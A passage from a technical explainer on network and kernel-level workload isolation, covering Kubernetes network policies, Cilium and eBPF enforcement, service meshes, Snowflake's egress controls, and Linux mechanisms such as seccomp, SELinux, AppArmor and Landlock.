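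        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:                         # on the usual port for lookups
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
```

The policy doesn't mention the database D, so C cannot open a connection to it. A isn't listed under `egress` either, because C replies to A but doesn't open connections to it.

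The last entry is easy to forget. C's software probably refers to the backup service by name, and has to look up the current address through the cluster's name service (DNS) before it can connect. A blanket denial of egress blocks these lookups, so without the entry, backups would fail even though the policy permits the connection to B. The entry also makes the name service one more workload that C can reach, and it belongs in any graph of the company's exposure.

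In this entry, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` form one item, so a destination must match both. A hyphen before `podSelector` would make them two items, and a destination would need to match only one. C could then connect on port 53 to every pod in the `kube-system` namespace, and to any pod in its own namespace with the label `k8s-app: kube-dns`.

If this were the company's only policy, 14 of the 20 possible connections among its workloads would remain. C's direct exposure would fall from four workloads to one, not counting the name service. But its transitive reach would still be four. No policy selects B, so an intruder who took over B could go on to W, A and D.

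The other workloads need policies too. Administrators often start by setting up default deny in a namespace, using a policy with an empty `podSelector`, which selects every pod there, and no permitted connections. Each of the company's seven connections then needs two permissions, one at each end. The company also has to let visitors connect to W and permit name lookups wherever software needs them. The standard format cannot apply a default to all namespaces at once, so someone has to add the default-deny policy to each new one.

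### Writing policies by hand and from code

A person can write the policies for five workloads by hand, and larger organisations do this too. In the test environment at CERN, one back-end service accepts connections only from three named front-end services, and its policy blocks all other traffic in both directions. An intruder in a front-end service could still exploit a flaw in the back end through the permitted connection, so Ali and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an intruder who compromises one service cannot compromise another. They report no test with an attacker.

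Manual work becomes difficult when there are many services that change often. Li and colleagues mention that Twitter had on the order of 1,000 services and 100,000 running copies of them in 2016. Their own system, AutoArmor, derives policies from source code:

1. It finds the places in each service's code that send requests over the network.
2. It traces the variables used there to work out each request's destination, type and path.
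3. It combines the results into a graph of which service calls which.
4. It turns the graph into access rules, removes redundant ones, and updates them when a new version of a service arrives.

The first step is manageable because programmers tend to reuse the same libraries. In the five open-source applications examined, the most popular library for each protocol accounted for at least half of the requests. The method needs access to the source code. It also assumes that the programmers are honest, because it would permit a request that a malicious programmer put in the code.

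A policy derived from code should not break jobs that run only once a year, because the code includes them, but it may permit too much. *Timeloops* (2022) makes this point about policies for system calls. Analysing code tends to allow too much because it covers every path the program might take, while watching the program run tends to allow too little because it covers only what happened during the observation. Network policies face the same trade-off. If A's code includes an optional feature that the company never switches on, a policy derived from that code may still permit the feature's connections.

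### Learning policies from traffic

Operators can write a policy without source code by recording traffic and permitting what appears in it. In *Unsupervised Learning for security of Enterprise networks by micro-segmentation*, Yousefi-Azar, Kaafar and Walker (2020) use network logs to group machines that behave alike, then write firewall rules between the groups. *Log2Policy* uses access logs to infer which services call one another, then generates detailed rules.

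A recording can miss rare but legitimate jobs. Suppose the example company relies on B to open connections to the other workloads and restore their files after a failure. A recording of a month without failures would contain no such connections, so the policy learned from it would block the restore.

Sampling makes this worse. *Learning to Customize Network Security Rules* (2017) used three weeks of traffic from a cloud provider whose routers recorded one packet in 4,000. If the sampling is random, a job that sends 20 packets has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in such a record.

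If an intruder already controls C and connects to D during the recording, the learned policy will permit that connection too. The company could require a connection to appear on, say, five different days before permitting it. This would exclude an intruder who was active for only one night, but also the restore job, and it would still permit an intruder who came back on five days. Frequency alone is not enough to distinguish an intruder's connections from legitimate ones, so someone who knows what the connections are for has to decide which to permit.

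*WAPP* (2026) measured this problem for a different kind of allow-list, one that describes acceptable text in the fields of a web page. For the username field of a test application, the system learned from 990 legitimate requests, to which the team added malicious ones that looked successful and had raised no alarm. With no malicious requests in the training data, the learned list blocked all ten test attacks. The results got worse very quickly:

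| Share of malicious requests in training | Share of test attacks admitted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% (about 2 requests) | 17% |
| 0.5% (about 5 requests) | 50% |
| 1% (about 10 requests) | 100% |

Filters on the training data restored full blocking, even when 10% of the requests were malicious. But the resulting policy also rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate entry in another application's free-text comment field. The main cause was a rule that allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the observed values.

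These percentages don't carry over to network connections, which are much less varied than text. A learner that permits every connection it has seen would be even more fragile, because it would permit a malicious connection after seeing it once.

### Trial runs and automatic checks

CISA recommends introducing microsegmentation in four phases, repeated for one part of the organisation at a time:

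1. Choose what to segment. An organisation might start with something easy and move on to its most valuable systems once it has experience.
2. Identify what the chosen systems depend on, and what depends on them. Recorded communications can supply a first list, which the organisation should then check for completeness.
3. Choose a policy. Smaller segments restrict an intruder more but take more work to build and maintain.
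4. Test the policy, then deploy it with monitoring and a way for users to report problems.

CISA suggests testing a policy in a permissive mode, in which the enforcement point reports violations but lets them through. One organisation in its guidance refined its policies this way with a pilot group of users before enforcing them. People can review the short list of unexpected connections, then permit a forgotten job and investigate an intruder. A forgotten job that doesn't run during the trial will still fail once the policy is enforced, which is one reason to follow CISA's advice to plan for reversing a change. The policy also doesn't contain intruders during the trial. The Kubernetes NetworkPolicy format can't log blocked or accepted connections, so trials in Kubernetes depend on the network plug-in or other tools.

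Software can also check a policy before anyone deploys it. The company might require that an intruder in C can never reach D, directly or through other workloads. A checker can search the graph of permitted connections for a path from C to D. It would accept the seven-connection policy and reject the version that lets B connect back. For large networks, checkers avoid testing every possible packet by grouping packets that match the same rules.

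Tools for writing and checking policies have existed for years. *AutoNet* (2024), on managing reachability in public clouds, cites checkers from as early as 2013, as well as programs that generate configurations from requirements or examples. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) presents topoS, a tool that helps administrators construct and verify access policies, including those for applications made of many small services. *Full-Life Cycle Intent-Driven Network Verification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes checks on the whole translation from a person's stated intention to the final configuration, and tries them on an access-control policy with conflicting intentions.

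A successful check proves only that the policy as written meets the stated requirement. The requirement may still be wrong or incomplete, labels may be on the wrong pods, and the network plug-in may not enforce the rules.

### Policies in practice

Bufalino and colleagues examined how well 287 open-source applications from six organisations handle this. The applications came as Helm charts, which are packages of configuration files for installing software on Kubernetes. For each chart, they analysed the files, installed the application in an empty cluster, and compared the ports that were actually open with those listed in the files. They did this twice to catch port numbers that change at each start. Finally, they searched all the charts for labels that would collide if the applications shared a cluster.

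They found 634 misconfigurations, or 2.2 per application, and 90% of the applications had at least one. (The paper's text gives higher averages for some groups of applications, but these don't follow from its own counts.)

| Misconfiguration | Instances | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No network policy in force | 241 | Any pod in the cluster can connect |
| Open port missing from the configuration | 188 | Administrators may not know that they should restrict it |
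| Listed port on which nothing listens | 67 | An intruder in the pod can listen there and intercept data |
| Colliding labels | 57 | Rules or requests can apply to the wrong pod |
| Port number that changes at each start | 35 | A rule cannot name the port in advance |
| Service that refers to a wrong port | 35 | Requests fail or reach an impostor |
| Pod on the host's own network | 11 | Network policies usually have no effect |

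Some of these led to working attacks. Concourse, a system for building and testing software, has a central component that sends commands to worker machines through ports whose numbers change. Any pod in the same cluster could reach these ports, and the team used them to run containers of its choosing on the workers.

Only 2 of the 46 charts that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintain for their own software lacked a policy in force, while nearly all the charts from the other four organisations lacked one. Some of the developers who publish charts for others replied that policies depend too much on each user's circumstances to belong in a shared package. One advised security-conscious users to start by allowing nothing and add permissions based on real traffic, which has the same problems as learning policies from recorded traffic. Wikimedia instead generates policies from the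 ports listed in its configuration files and deliberately leaves private ports off the list, so some of its "misconfigurations" were intentional.

Network policies were included in 101 charts, and the team switched on those that were off by default. Even so, 18 of these applications had misconfigured ports that were still reachable from elsewhere in the cluster. None of the 11 existing security tools compared found every type of problem, and only one gave any indication of colliding labels.

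The study tested default settings, to which some users will add their own policies, and a misconfiguration is not necessarily exploitable. But the developers who replied accepted the reported issues as misconfigurations, and five organisations fixed problems in about 30 applications.

Evidence on how many clusters use network policies comes mostly from companies that sell security products. The most common figure is from a report by the cloud security company Wiz (2023), which scanned over 200,000 cloud accounts and found that 9% of clusters used network policies to separate traffic inside the cluster. Farkiani and colleagues repeated this figure in 2025. The public summary of Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025), based on a similar number of accounts, gives no new figure, so the 9% is now at least three years old.

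Pelletier (2024), writing for Fairwinds, which sells Kubernetes management software, reports a somewhat later and higher figure. Across more than 330,000 workloads from hundreds of organisations, 37% of organisations had a network policy in place, and 58% lacked one on most of their workloads. This doesn't show that adoption quadrupled in a year, because Wiz counted clusters and Fairwinds counted organisations. A company with policies in one of its ten clusters could count as an adopter in Fairwinds' data, while only one of its ten clusters would count in Wiz's.

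## What network enforcement sees and blocks

Network policies govern traffic, and kernel-level policies govern what a process may ask the operating system to do. Despite their names, the Linux kernel often enforces both. Cilium, an open-source network plug-in for Kubernetes, attaches eBPF programs to hooks in the kernel, where they check each packet's sender and destination and drop packets the policy forbids. Calico, another plug-in, can enforce network policies through the same type of hook. *Meshlib* cites the Cilium project's own reports that over 60% of surveyed clusters use Cilium, but a cluster can run Cilium without having any policies to enforce.

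Suppose an intruder in the converter C reads a file of passwords, starts a scanning program and tries to connect to the database D. Only the last step produces a packet, so a network policy can block only that step. The first two use system calls, which a kernel-level policy could block. A packet doesn't identify which program inside C sent it, so a network policy usually treats the intruder's program and the real converter alike.

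### A packet's path from the converter to the backup service

Suppose C and the backup service B run in containers on two different hosts, and Cilium enforces the policy that lets C connect to B on port 8443. Each container's network interface is one end of a veth pair, which Cilium's documentation describes as a virtual wire between the container and the host. Whatever C sends comes out at the host's end, where Cilium attaches an eBPF program. An intruder in C can send any packet but can't remove the program, because it is outside the container.

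A new connection from C to B goes through these steps:

1. The converter's software makes a system call to open the connection. The kernel sends the first packet of the handshake, the short exchange that sets up a connection, into C's end of the wire.
2. At the host's end, the eBPF program searches the connection-tracking table, a record of the connections already under way. It finds no entry because this connection is new.
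3. The program looks up the destination address and finds B's identity, a number that Cilium assigns to all pods with the same labels.
4. It looks for B's identity, port 8443 and the protocol in C's policy table. The table permits this combination, so the program records the connection and forwards the packet.
5. The packet travels to B's host. If Cilium uses a tunnel between the hosts, the outer header of the packet includes C's identity.
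6. Before the packet enters B's container, another eBPF program checks it against B's own policy. According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal technical blog, this check uses the sender's identity, the destination port and the protocol.
7. B replies. The programs on both hosts match the reply to the recorded connection and let it through.

If C tries to connect to D instead, the program drops the packet at step 4. C receives no answer, and the attempt times out.

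Each entry in the tracking table contains a connection's addresses, ports, protocol and direction, according to youngju.dev. The direction matters because B may reply on a connection that C opened but may not use that entry to open a new connection to C.

Tracking connections also reduces policy checking. In one configuration described in Cilium's *Life of a Packet*, the handshake goes through the policy check, but afterwards only rules about individual requests apply. Calico has a similar fast path for established connections. Most checking therefore happens when a connection opens, and an intruder who later takes over C also gets C's existing connections.

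This arrangement relies on the hosts not being compromised. An intruder who escapes from C's container and takes over its host could skip the check at step 4. The intruder might also put a false identity in the tunnel header at step 5, which the check at B's end would then use.

### Switches, hypervisors, hosts and proxies

Administrators could enforce the same rule at other points along the path.

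| Enforcement point | Traffic covered | Information available | What an intruder must control to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, router or network firewall | Packets that pass through the device | Addresses and ports, and contents if nobody has encrypted them | The device |
| Hypervisor | Packets entering or leaving each virtual machine | The same, plus which virtual machine sent the packet | The hypervisor |
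| Host kernel | Packets entering or leaving each container | The same, plus which container sent the packet and its labels | The host's kernel |
| Proxy | Connections redirected to the proxy | Individual requests, if the proxy can decrypt them | The proxy or the redirection |

Enforcement points close to a workload tend to have more information about it but are less independent of it. A switch can miss packets between workloads on the same host. But if an intruder takes over the host, the switch keeps working, while the checks in the host's kernel do not.

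The choice also depends on who manages the hardware. In CISA's comparison, hypervisor controls suit organisations that manage the hardware under their virtual machines, so a company that rents machines in a public cloud would normally have to use its provider's controls.

Even within one host, it matters where a filter runs. Cilium can attach a program to the network driver, where it runs before the kernel does anything else with an incoming packet. This is the fastest place to discard a flood of unwanted traffic. Cilium applies most of its policy at a slightly later hook, after the kernel has extracted more information about the packet.

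### Rules for host names

Labels only work for workloads inside the cluster. Suppose application server A has to send payments through an outside company at `api.payments.example`. The IP addresses behind that name may change at any time, so the policy should refer to the name. But packets are sent to IP addresses, so something has to translate the name into its current addresses.

Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* explains how its host-name rules do this. When A looks up the name, Cilium routes the lookup through its own DNS proxy, reads the answer, and adds the address to A's allow-list. When A then connects, the kernel compares the destination with the list, as it would for a rule written with a fixed address. Cilium respects the expiry time in the DNS answer and by default keeps up to 50 addresses per name for each workload, but it doesn't remove an address while a connection is using it.

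Under default deny, this design also blocks an intruder in A who looks up a forbidden name through an outside service that Cilium doesn't intercept, or who skips the lookup and connects straight to an address, because in either case Cilium has added nothing to the list.

The DNS proxy runs in user space, and if it stops, name lookups fail for every workload on the host. Malla (2025), in *Challenges with implementing in-kernel FQDN policies using eBPF*, describes work at Microsoft that removed this dependence by reading DNS answers inside the kernel, which also reduced latency for the slowest requests. The hard part was writing programs that the eBPF verifier would accept. DNS messages are compressed in a way that is awkward to parse with the simple loops the verifier allows, and the developers spent days or weeks working out why it rejected some programs. A newer kernel sometimes accepted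 the same program unchanged.

A host-name rule also has all the limitations of an address rule, because it is converted into one. Huitema, writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, notes that many services now share servers, so an address and port no longer identify one service. Content delivery networks, which host websites for many organisations, are the extreme case. If the payment company uses one, A's permission to reach its address may also let A reach thousands of unrelated sites, including one that the intruder has rented.

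A server that hosts several sites must know which one a visitor wants before it can present the right certificate, so clients state the site's name in the first message of TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Cilium's *Layer 4 Policies* describes rules that check this server name. In a note on the code change that introduced these rules, Cilium's developers explain that the name travels unencrypted, so a proxy can check it without decrypting the connection.

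Such a rule stops ordinary software from reaching the wrong site, but an intruder can choose what name to send. The documentation of Apache Traffic Server, a web proxy, warns that a malicious user may put a different name in the greeting to get a more lenient policy. An intruder in A could put `api.payments.example` in the greeting, then use the encrypted connection to request a page from their own site on the same server. This works only if the server accepts the mismatch, which the company can't control. A newer extension to TLS can encrypt the server name, which again leaves the enforcement point little more than an address to check.

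### Rules for individual requests

Port rules can't distinguish between two operations that a service offers on the same port. In the login example from *Meshlib*, finding an account by name and creating a new one both use port 8080 of the user-management service. The login service only needs to find accounts, but an intruder who controls the login service could also create an account and use it to return later.

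The permitted and forbidden requests differ in their text. Both services use HTTP, the protocol of the web, in which a request begins with a method, such as GET or POST, and a path. The permitted request asks for `/users/user-by-username` and the forbidden one for `/users/create-user`. A policy can therefore let the login service connect to port 8080 and send POST requests only to the first path. A policy has less to check when a protocol carries less information. For plain TCP traffic, Istio's *DNS Proxying* notes, a proxy may have only a destination address and port to work with.

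Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describes how these rules behave. Where it can, Cilium answers a forbidden web request with an "access denied" message instead of dropping packets. This is easier for a developer to diagnose than a timeout, but it also immediately reveals to an intruder that the service exists and that a policy is blocking the request. As with Kubernetes' own policies, a broader rule can cancel a narrower one. If one rule permits certain requests on a port and another permits the port without restricting requests, the first rule's restriction has no effect.

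Cilium checks HTTP requests outside the kernel, because the verifier limits how complex an eBPF program can be. The kernel redirects the connection to Envoy, a user-space proxy that all workloads on the host share. Envoy parses the request and, if the policy permits it, writes it out again for the application, which has to parse it a second time. *Meshlib* measured roughly three times the latency and processor use of enforcement without request rules. Parsing the protocol accounted for 62% to 77% of the latency overhead.

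This overhead hardly matters for one request, but one user click can set off a chain of requests between services, and each request adds the overhead again.

### Encryption and service meshes

Encryption hides traffic from most enforcement points as well as from intruders listening on the network. If C encrypts its uploads to B, the program on the host can still read the addresses and ports, and possibly the server name, but not the method, path or contents. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that lets C write only to its own folder on B.

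One remedy is to have a proxy decrypt the connection, check the requests and encrypt them again. Cilium's guide to inspecting TLS connections describes this for traffic such as calls to an outside service. The workload has to accept a certificate from the proxy in place of the real server's. The proxy handles everything that passes through it in plain text, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

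A service mesh avoids impersonating the server, at least for traffic inside the organisation, by taking over the encryption itself. In the usual design, each workload has a small proxy beside it, called a sidecar. Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, uses Envoy for this. When A sends a file to C, the exchange goes as follows:

1. A's software sends an ordinary unencrypted request, and the network settings in A's pod redirect it to A's sidecar.
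2. The two sidecars exchange certificates, and each verifies which workload the other represents.
3. A's sidecar encrypts the request and sends it.
4. C's sidecar decrypts the request and compares the sender, method and path with the policy.
5. If the policy permits the request, C's sidecar passes it on to the converter.

The traffic crosses the network encrypted, but each sidecar can read it. *Microsegmented Cloud Network Architecture Using Open-Source Tools for a Zero Trust Foundation* (Arora and Hastings, 2024) combines Istio with Calico. Calico enforces address and port rules on the host, and Istio handles certificates, encryption and rules about requests. The two don't duplicate each other, because Calico can't read a request that a sidecar has encrypted. In Istio's strict mode, a sidecar also rejects connections without a valid certificate, so an intruder in C who bypasses C's own sidecar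 would still be rejected by a receiver that uses this mode.

*Hard-Earned Lessons in Access Control at Scale* (Mahto and Singh, 2025) describes a central proxy at LinkedIn that decrypts employees' connections to internal applications. It checks both the user and the device and logs each decision with the path of the request. These logs give investigators far more information than a list of addresses. But if the proxy fails or is misconfigured, employees could lose access to many applications at once. Mahto and Singh recommend keeping separate access routes for critical tasks such as incident response. Those routes need their own rules, because otherwise they become an easy way around the proxy.

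### Checking requests inside the application

*Meshlib* tries to avoid the overhead of a proxy by moving the check into the receiving application. The application has to parse each request anyway, so a small library inside it checks the parsed request against the policy before the rest of the program handles it. Cilium's eBPF programs still control which workloads can connect.

The library gets its policies from the Cilium software on the same host. Cilium keeps sending traffic through Envoy until the library confirms that it has installed the current policy, so traffic should be checked throughout the switch. The library also keeps a table that maps addresses to workloads. If a new pod connects before the table includes it, the library treats the sender as unknown and refuses its requests. Applications without the library keep using Envoy.

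The team tested the system on TrainTicket, a sample ticket-booking application, with 126 policies across 37 services. It had lower latency than Istio, Linkerd (another mesh) and unmodified Cilium, and its advantage over unmodified Cilium was clearest for the slowest 1% of requests. The test ran on a single machine and the application became overloaded at about 100 requests per second, so the results give little indication of how the system would perform in a large cluster. The library is available for only one Java framework.

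*Meshlib* acknowledges that its boundary is weaker than a sidecar's, because a compromised application could bypass a check that runs inside it. In the login example, the check runs in the user-management service, so an intruder in the login service can't switch it off. An intruder in the user-management service could, but they can already create accounts there without sending a request. The weaker boundary matters more if the intruder exploits a bug in the code that reads requests. That code has to run before the library can make its decision, so any sender who can reach the port can attack it, even without permission to use any operation. With a sidecar, the malformed request would reach the proxy's code first.

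### Address rules without help from the network

A service mesh depends on the network plug-in to enforce rules about addresses, and some plug-ins don't enforce them. Farkiani and colleagues built a prototype that enforces these rules within the mesh. It creates an overlay, a virtual network whose packets travel inside the packets of the real one. Each workload gets an overlay address, and a component beside it wraps outgoing packets and adds the 32-bit key that the receiver requires. By default, the packet then goes to a separate policy proxy, which checks the sender's and receiver's overlay addresses against its allow-list. The receiver checks the key and drops any traffic for its services that arrives outside the overlay.

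The wrapping adds 36 bytes to each packet. In tests with Istio, the average latency of a web request was:

| Setup | Average latency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Kubernetes network with Calico, direct connection | 1.2 ms |
| Overlay, direct connection | 1.8 ms |
| Overlay, through the policy proxy | 2.1 ms |

So the overlay added 0.6 milliseconds and the proxy another 0.3. Farkiani and colleagues also report that their system was about 3 milliseconds faster than ordinary Kubernetes on two other routes. It was faster mostly because the Kubernetes proxies on those routes ended each connection and opened a new one, while the prototype's proxy only forwarded packets.

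The results come from at least 30 requests per route, with all pods on one machine. In a real cluster, a detour through a policy proxy on another machine would take longer. The fast direct route is also less secure because it skips the policy proxy and relies on the keys alone. The component that drops outside traffic runs inside the workload's own pod, so an intruder who gained administrative rights over the pod's network could remove the component's rules. They couldn't remove a program attached to the host's end of the pod's network connection.

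### Two independent checks at Snowflake

Snowflake, a cloud data company, lets customers run their own code on its machines, and that code often needs to contact outside services. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2026) describe the system that controls this outbound traffic in *SNAS*. They assume that customers' code may be malicious and that an intruder may have taken over the machine it runs on, so they can't rely on a single check in that machine's kernel.

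Each job runs in its own sandbox and gets its own policy:

1. The customer lists the outside services the job may contact, usually by host name.
2. When the job starts, a central service looks up the names, compiles a list of permitted addresses and ports, and signs it cryptographically.
3. The central service sends the signed policy to the machine that will run the job and to a group of egress proxies.
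4. The sandbox has a virtual wire to its host, like C's. An eBPF program at the host's end checks the destination of every packet, then logs and blocks any that the policy doesn't permit.
5. The host wraps each permitted packet in another packet, labels it with the policy's identification number, and sends it to an egress proxy.
6. The proxy unwraps the packet, finds the policy by its number and checks the destination again. It replaces the sandbox's private address with a public one and sends the packet to the internet.

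An intruder who controls the host can disable the check at step 4 but not the one at step 6. They also can't give the proxy a more permissive policy, because only the central service has the key to sign one. They might try labelling a packet with the number of another job's policy. The proxies limit this by checking that the machine is authorised to run jobs for that job's customer account. But a compromised machine could presumably still use the permissions of any job it was legitimately running.

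If an egress proxy fails, its connections break and the job has to reconnect through another proxy. This interrupts work briefly but never lets traffic out unchecked.

The eBPF enforcement took less than 10 microseconds at the 90th percentile and less than 50 at the 99th. Wrapping the packet added a few microseconds more. A proxy in user space had at least ten times the overhead per request. These figures cover only processing on the machine, not the extra trip to the egress proxy, which accounts for most of the delay the system adds. A single connection reached over 90% of the network card's maximum speed, and total throughput rose in proportion to the number of connections.

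Most of the measurements come from two years of live use with millions of jobs a day, which makes them more convincing than a test on one machine. But Snowflake is evaluating its own product and gives few absolute numbers. For example, it says only that the first check blocked a "substantial" number of attempted violations. It also reports that nobody has observed a violation getting past both checks. Sharma and colleagues note that this is not a formal guarantee. The record would also omit any successful violation that nobody noticed.

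The system checks only addresses and ports. It doesn't decrypt customers' traffic, so it can't distinguish two requests to the same server, or two sites that share an address. The policy also stays fixed while a job runs, so a long job could lose access to an outside service that moves to a new address partway through.

### Limits on bandwidth

Snowflake also limits how fast each job can send data. An eBPF program calculates the earliest time each packet may leave, based on the packet's size, the permitted rate and the previous packet's departure time. The kernel holds the packet until then. At a limit of 100 megabits per second, for instance, the next packet must wait at least 0.12 milliseconds after a 1,500-byte packet.

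Sharma and colleagues compared this method with two older ones:

| Method | Deviation from the set rate |
|---|---|
| Departure times set with eBPF | ±2% |
| Linux's token bucket filter | ±8% |
| Limiter in user space | ±12% |

The rates that different customers received at the same time also varied by less than 3%, compared with up to 15% for the token bucket.

The main purpose of a bandwidth limit is to stop one customer's job from slowing down everyone else's, but it also limits how quickly an intruder can copy data out through a permitted connection. At 10 megabits per second, copying 100 gigabytes would take about 22 hours, which gives defenders some time to notice, though a password or an encryption key would still fit in a single packet. Snowflake's limits are probably too loose to delay a thief much, since it sets them at multiples of the highest rates seen in normal use, and very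 few jobs reach them.

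## What kernel-level enforcement sees and blocks

A kernel-level policy can block steps that a network policy misses, such as an intruder in the converter C reading a password file or starting a scanning program. Linux has several mechanisms for this, which act at different points in a system call and have access to different information.

### How the converter opens a file

Suppose C has saved a customer's document as `/srv/work/report.doc` and now opens it to convert it.

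1. The converter's software puts the number of the "open" call and its arguments into the processor's registers and hands control to the kernel. One argument specifies reading or writing. Another is the memory address where the text `/srv/work/report.doc` begins.
2. If C has a seccomp filter, the kernel runs it. The filter receives the call number and the argument values, including the memory address but not the text stored there.
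3. The kernel copies the path from C's memory into its own.
4. The kernel follows the path through directories and links until it finds its own record of the file, called the inode.
5. It checks the file's ordinary permissions, which depend on the owner and on who else may read or write it.
6. It calls a security hook. Here SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock and eBPF programs can each examine the file and the process, and any of them can refuse.
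7. If none does, C receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file in later calls.
8. The kernel calls another security hook whenever C reads or writes through that descriptor.

*MP 4*, a University of Illinois course assignment on writing a security module, gives the order of steps 5 and 6. Because the kernel checks ordinary permissions first, the hooks never receive requests that those permissions have refused, so a log of refusals at the hooks will omit some of an intruder's failed attempts. *Linux Security Module Framework*, a paper on the hooks' design, says that access-control systems of this kind normally check in the opposite order. The designers accepted the difference because following the normal order would have put copies of the same hook all over the kernel.

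### Seccomp

With seccomp, a process gives the kernel a filter for its own future system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes the purpose as reducing how much of the kernel a program can reach. Most programs never use many of the available calls, any of which may have a bug. A file converter doesn't need to load kernel modules or mount disks, so a filter can refuse those calls without affecting its work.

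The filter can allow each call, log it, return an error, refer it to a supervising program, or kill the process before the call executes. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest action any of them returns. Child processes inherit the filters, so an intruder can't escape them by starting another program.

A seccomp filter can't read what is stored at a memory address, so it can't let C open files in `/srv/work` but not in `/etc`. The "connect" call also passes its destination as a memory address, so a filter can forbid all connections but can't permit B and forbid D. But it can forbid whole kinds of socket (the endpoints programs use to communicate), because a program requests each kind by number. According to the documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and should be combined with other controls.

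A filter also has to check which system call convention the program used, because some processors support more than one and the same number can refer to different system calls under each.

### When the arguments change after the check

A monitoring tool could follow the memory address and read the path, but the path is in C's memory, where C can change it. Suppose the tool reads a harmless path at step 2 and approves the call, and then another thread of the converter overwrites the path before the kernel copies it at step 3. The kernel then opens a file the tool never checked. Aqua Security's *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions* describes the same problem in the company's own monitoring tool, which could report that a program had started `/bin/ls` when the kernel had started `/bin/bash`.

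Seccomp filters avoid this race because they never read the program's memory. The race can still occur when a supervising program decides on a filter's behalf. If the supervisor reads the path, approves it and lets the original call continue, the kernel will read C's memory again, and the path may have changed. It is safer for the supervisor to open the file itself and pass C the descriptor.

Isovalent is the company behind Tetragon, an open-source security tool that enforces policies with eBPF. Isovalent's *File Monitoring with eBPF and Tetragon (Part 1)* recommends checking after the kernel has made its own copy, which C can't alter. The security hook at step 6 runs after that copy is made. It also receives the file that the kernel is about to open, once the kernel has followed any links.

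A single hook can also catch several ways of reading and writing a file. According to Tetragon's *Filename access*, programs can do this through several families of system calls, including some designed for speed, and all of them pass through the hook at step 8. A filter that blocked only the "write" call would miss the others. Tetragon's example policy still needs two more hooks, one for programs that map a file into memory and one for calls that change a file's length.

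Even a check in the right place can fail to identify the file. The example policy compares file names, so it misses a program that reaches the file through a hard link (a second name for the same file). A kernel upgrade can also disable the policy completely. Linux 6.2 replaced one of the policy's three hooks, so the unmodified policy doesn't load on newer kernels, and Tetragon reports nothing from the other two hooks either.

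### SELinux and AppArmor

The hooks belong to the Linux Security Modules framework. In *Linux Security Modules*, Smalley, Fraser and Vance trace it to March 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented SELinux to the kernel's developers. Several projects already had competing access-control designs, each with its own modified kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, proposed a general set of hooks that any of them could use, and this became part of the main kernel in December 2003. The framework enforces nothing by itself. It provides the hooks and attaches security fields to processes, files and packets, where a module can store its own information.

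The Linux kernel documentation lists SELinux and AppArmor among the larger modules that use the hooks. With both, an administrator writes the policy and the program has no control over it.

SELinux gives every process and file a label. A rule might let processes labelled `converter_t` read files labelled `upload_t`. The label belongs to the file, so renaming the file doesn't change who may read it. But an administrator has to label everything correctly, and a complete policy can involve a very large number of labels and rules.

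AppArmor attaches a profile to each program. The converter's profile could contain the line `/srv/work/** rw,`, which lets it read and write everything under `/srv/work`. Profiles are easier to read than SELinux policies, but they identify files by path, so administrators have to watch for other paths to the same file.

### Landlock

Landlock, a newer security module, lets an ordinary program restrict itself without help from an administrator. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the module's documentation, explains that the program lists the kinds of action the kernel should control. The kernel then refuses all of those except the ones the program's rules permit. The restrictions also apply to any child processes the program starts later, and neither the program nor its children can remove them. A developer can therefore have the converter restrict itself at startup, before it reads a stranger's file,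 so that an intruder who later takes it over is under the same restrictions.

A program can add further sets of rules, up to a limit of 16, and an action is allowed only if every set permits it. With Kubernetes network policies, by contrast, one permissive policy is enough to override a strict one.

Landlock originally controlled access to files. It can now also control TCP and UDP ports and the local sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate. The October 2026 version of its documentation adds capabilities (individual administrator privileges) and namespaces (the private views of the system that containers use).

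Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses. If C may connect to port 8443, Landlock lets it connect to that port on any machine, so a network policy has to limit it to B. Landlock also can't yet restrict some file operations, such as changing a file's permissions or owner. A program keeps access to files it opened before restricting itself, much as a connection may survive a change in network policy.

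The protection also depends on the kernel's version. Salaün recommends that programs check which restrictions the kernel supports and use as many as they can. This keeps software working on older machines. However, a converter that restricts its ports on one host may leave them all open on another without raising an error.

### Refusing, observing and killing

eBPF programs can use the same security hooks. In the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, a privileged user attaches a program to a hook, and the program refuses an action by returning an error code. The documentation's example prevents a process from changing the protection on its heap, an area of memory where programs keep working data.

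The kernel has many other places to attach eBPF programs, and most are only for observation. Tracepoints are fixed points that report events, and kprobes can attach to almost any function in the kernel. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways of going beyond a report:

- Tetragon can override a function, so that the function never runs and the caller gets an error. Generally this works only for system calls and security checks.
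- It can send the process a signal that kills it. The operation that triggered the signal may still finish, so a process that Tetragon kills for writing to a file may already have changed the file.

Tetragon therefore advises combining the two when the operation must not happen. Haesbaert, writing for the software company Elastic, also prefers refusing the operation at a security hook. Elastic considered killing the process as a fallback for older kernels and other processor types, where eBPF programs couldn't use the security hooks.

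Killing the process works well enough against some attacks. For example, an intruder who has just opened a password file gains little if the process dies before it can use the contents. But killing the process doesn't restore a file that the intruder has already overwritten, and it also stops the converter's legitimate work.

| Mechanism | Who sets the policy | What rules refer to |
|---|---|---|
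| Seccomp | The program, or whatever starts it | Call numbers and raw argument values |
| SELinux | An administrator | Labels on processes, files and other objects |
| AppArmor | An administrator | Programs and file paths |
| Landlock | The program, or whatever starts it | Files, directories, ports, capabilities and namespaces |
| Tetragon | An administrator | Processes, pods and the arguments of the hooked function |

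Seccomp, AppArmor, Landlock and Tetragon were designed for ordinary software, but *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use them to sandbox AI agents.

### A kernel-level policy for the converter

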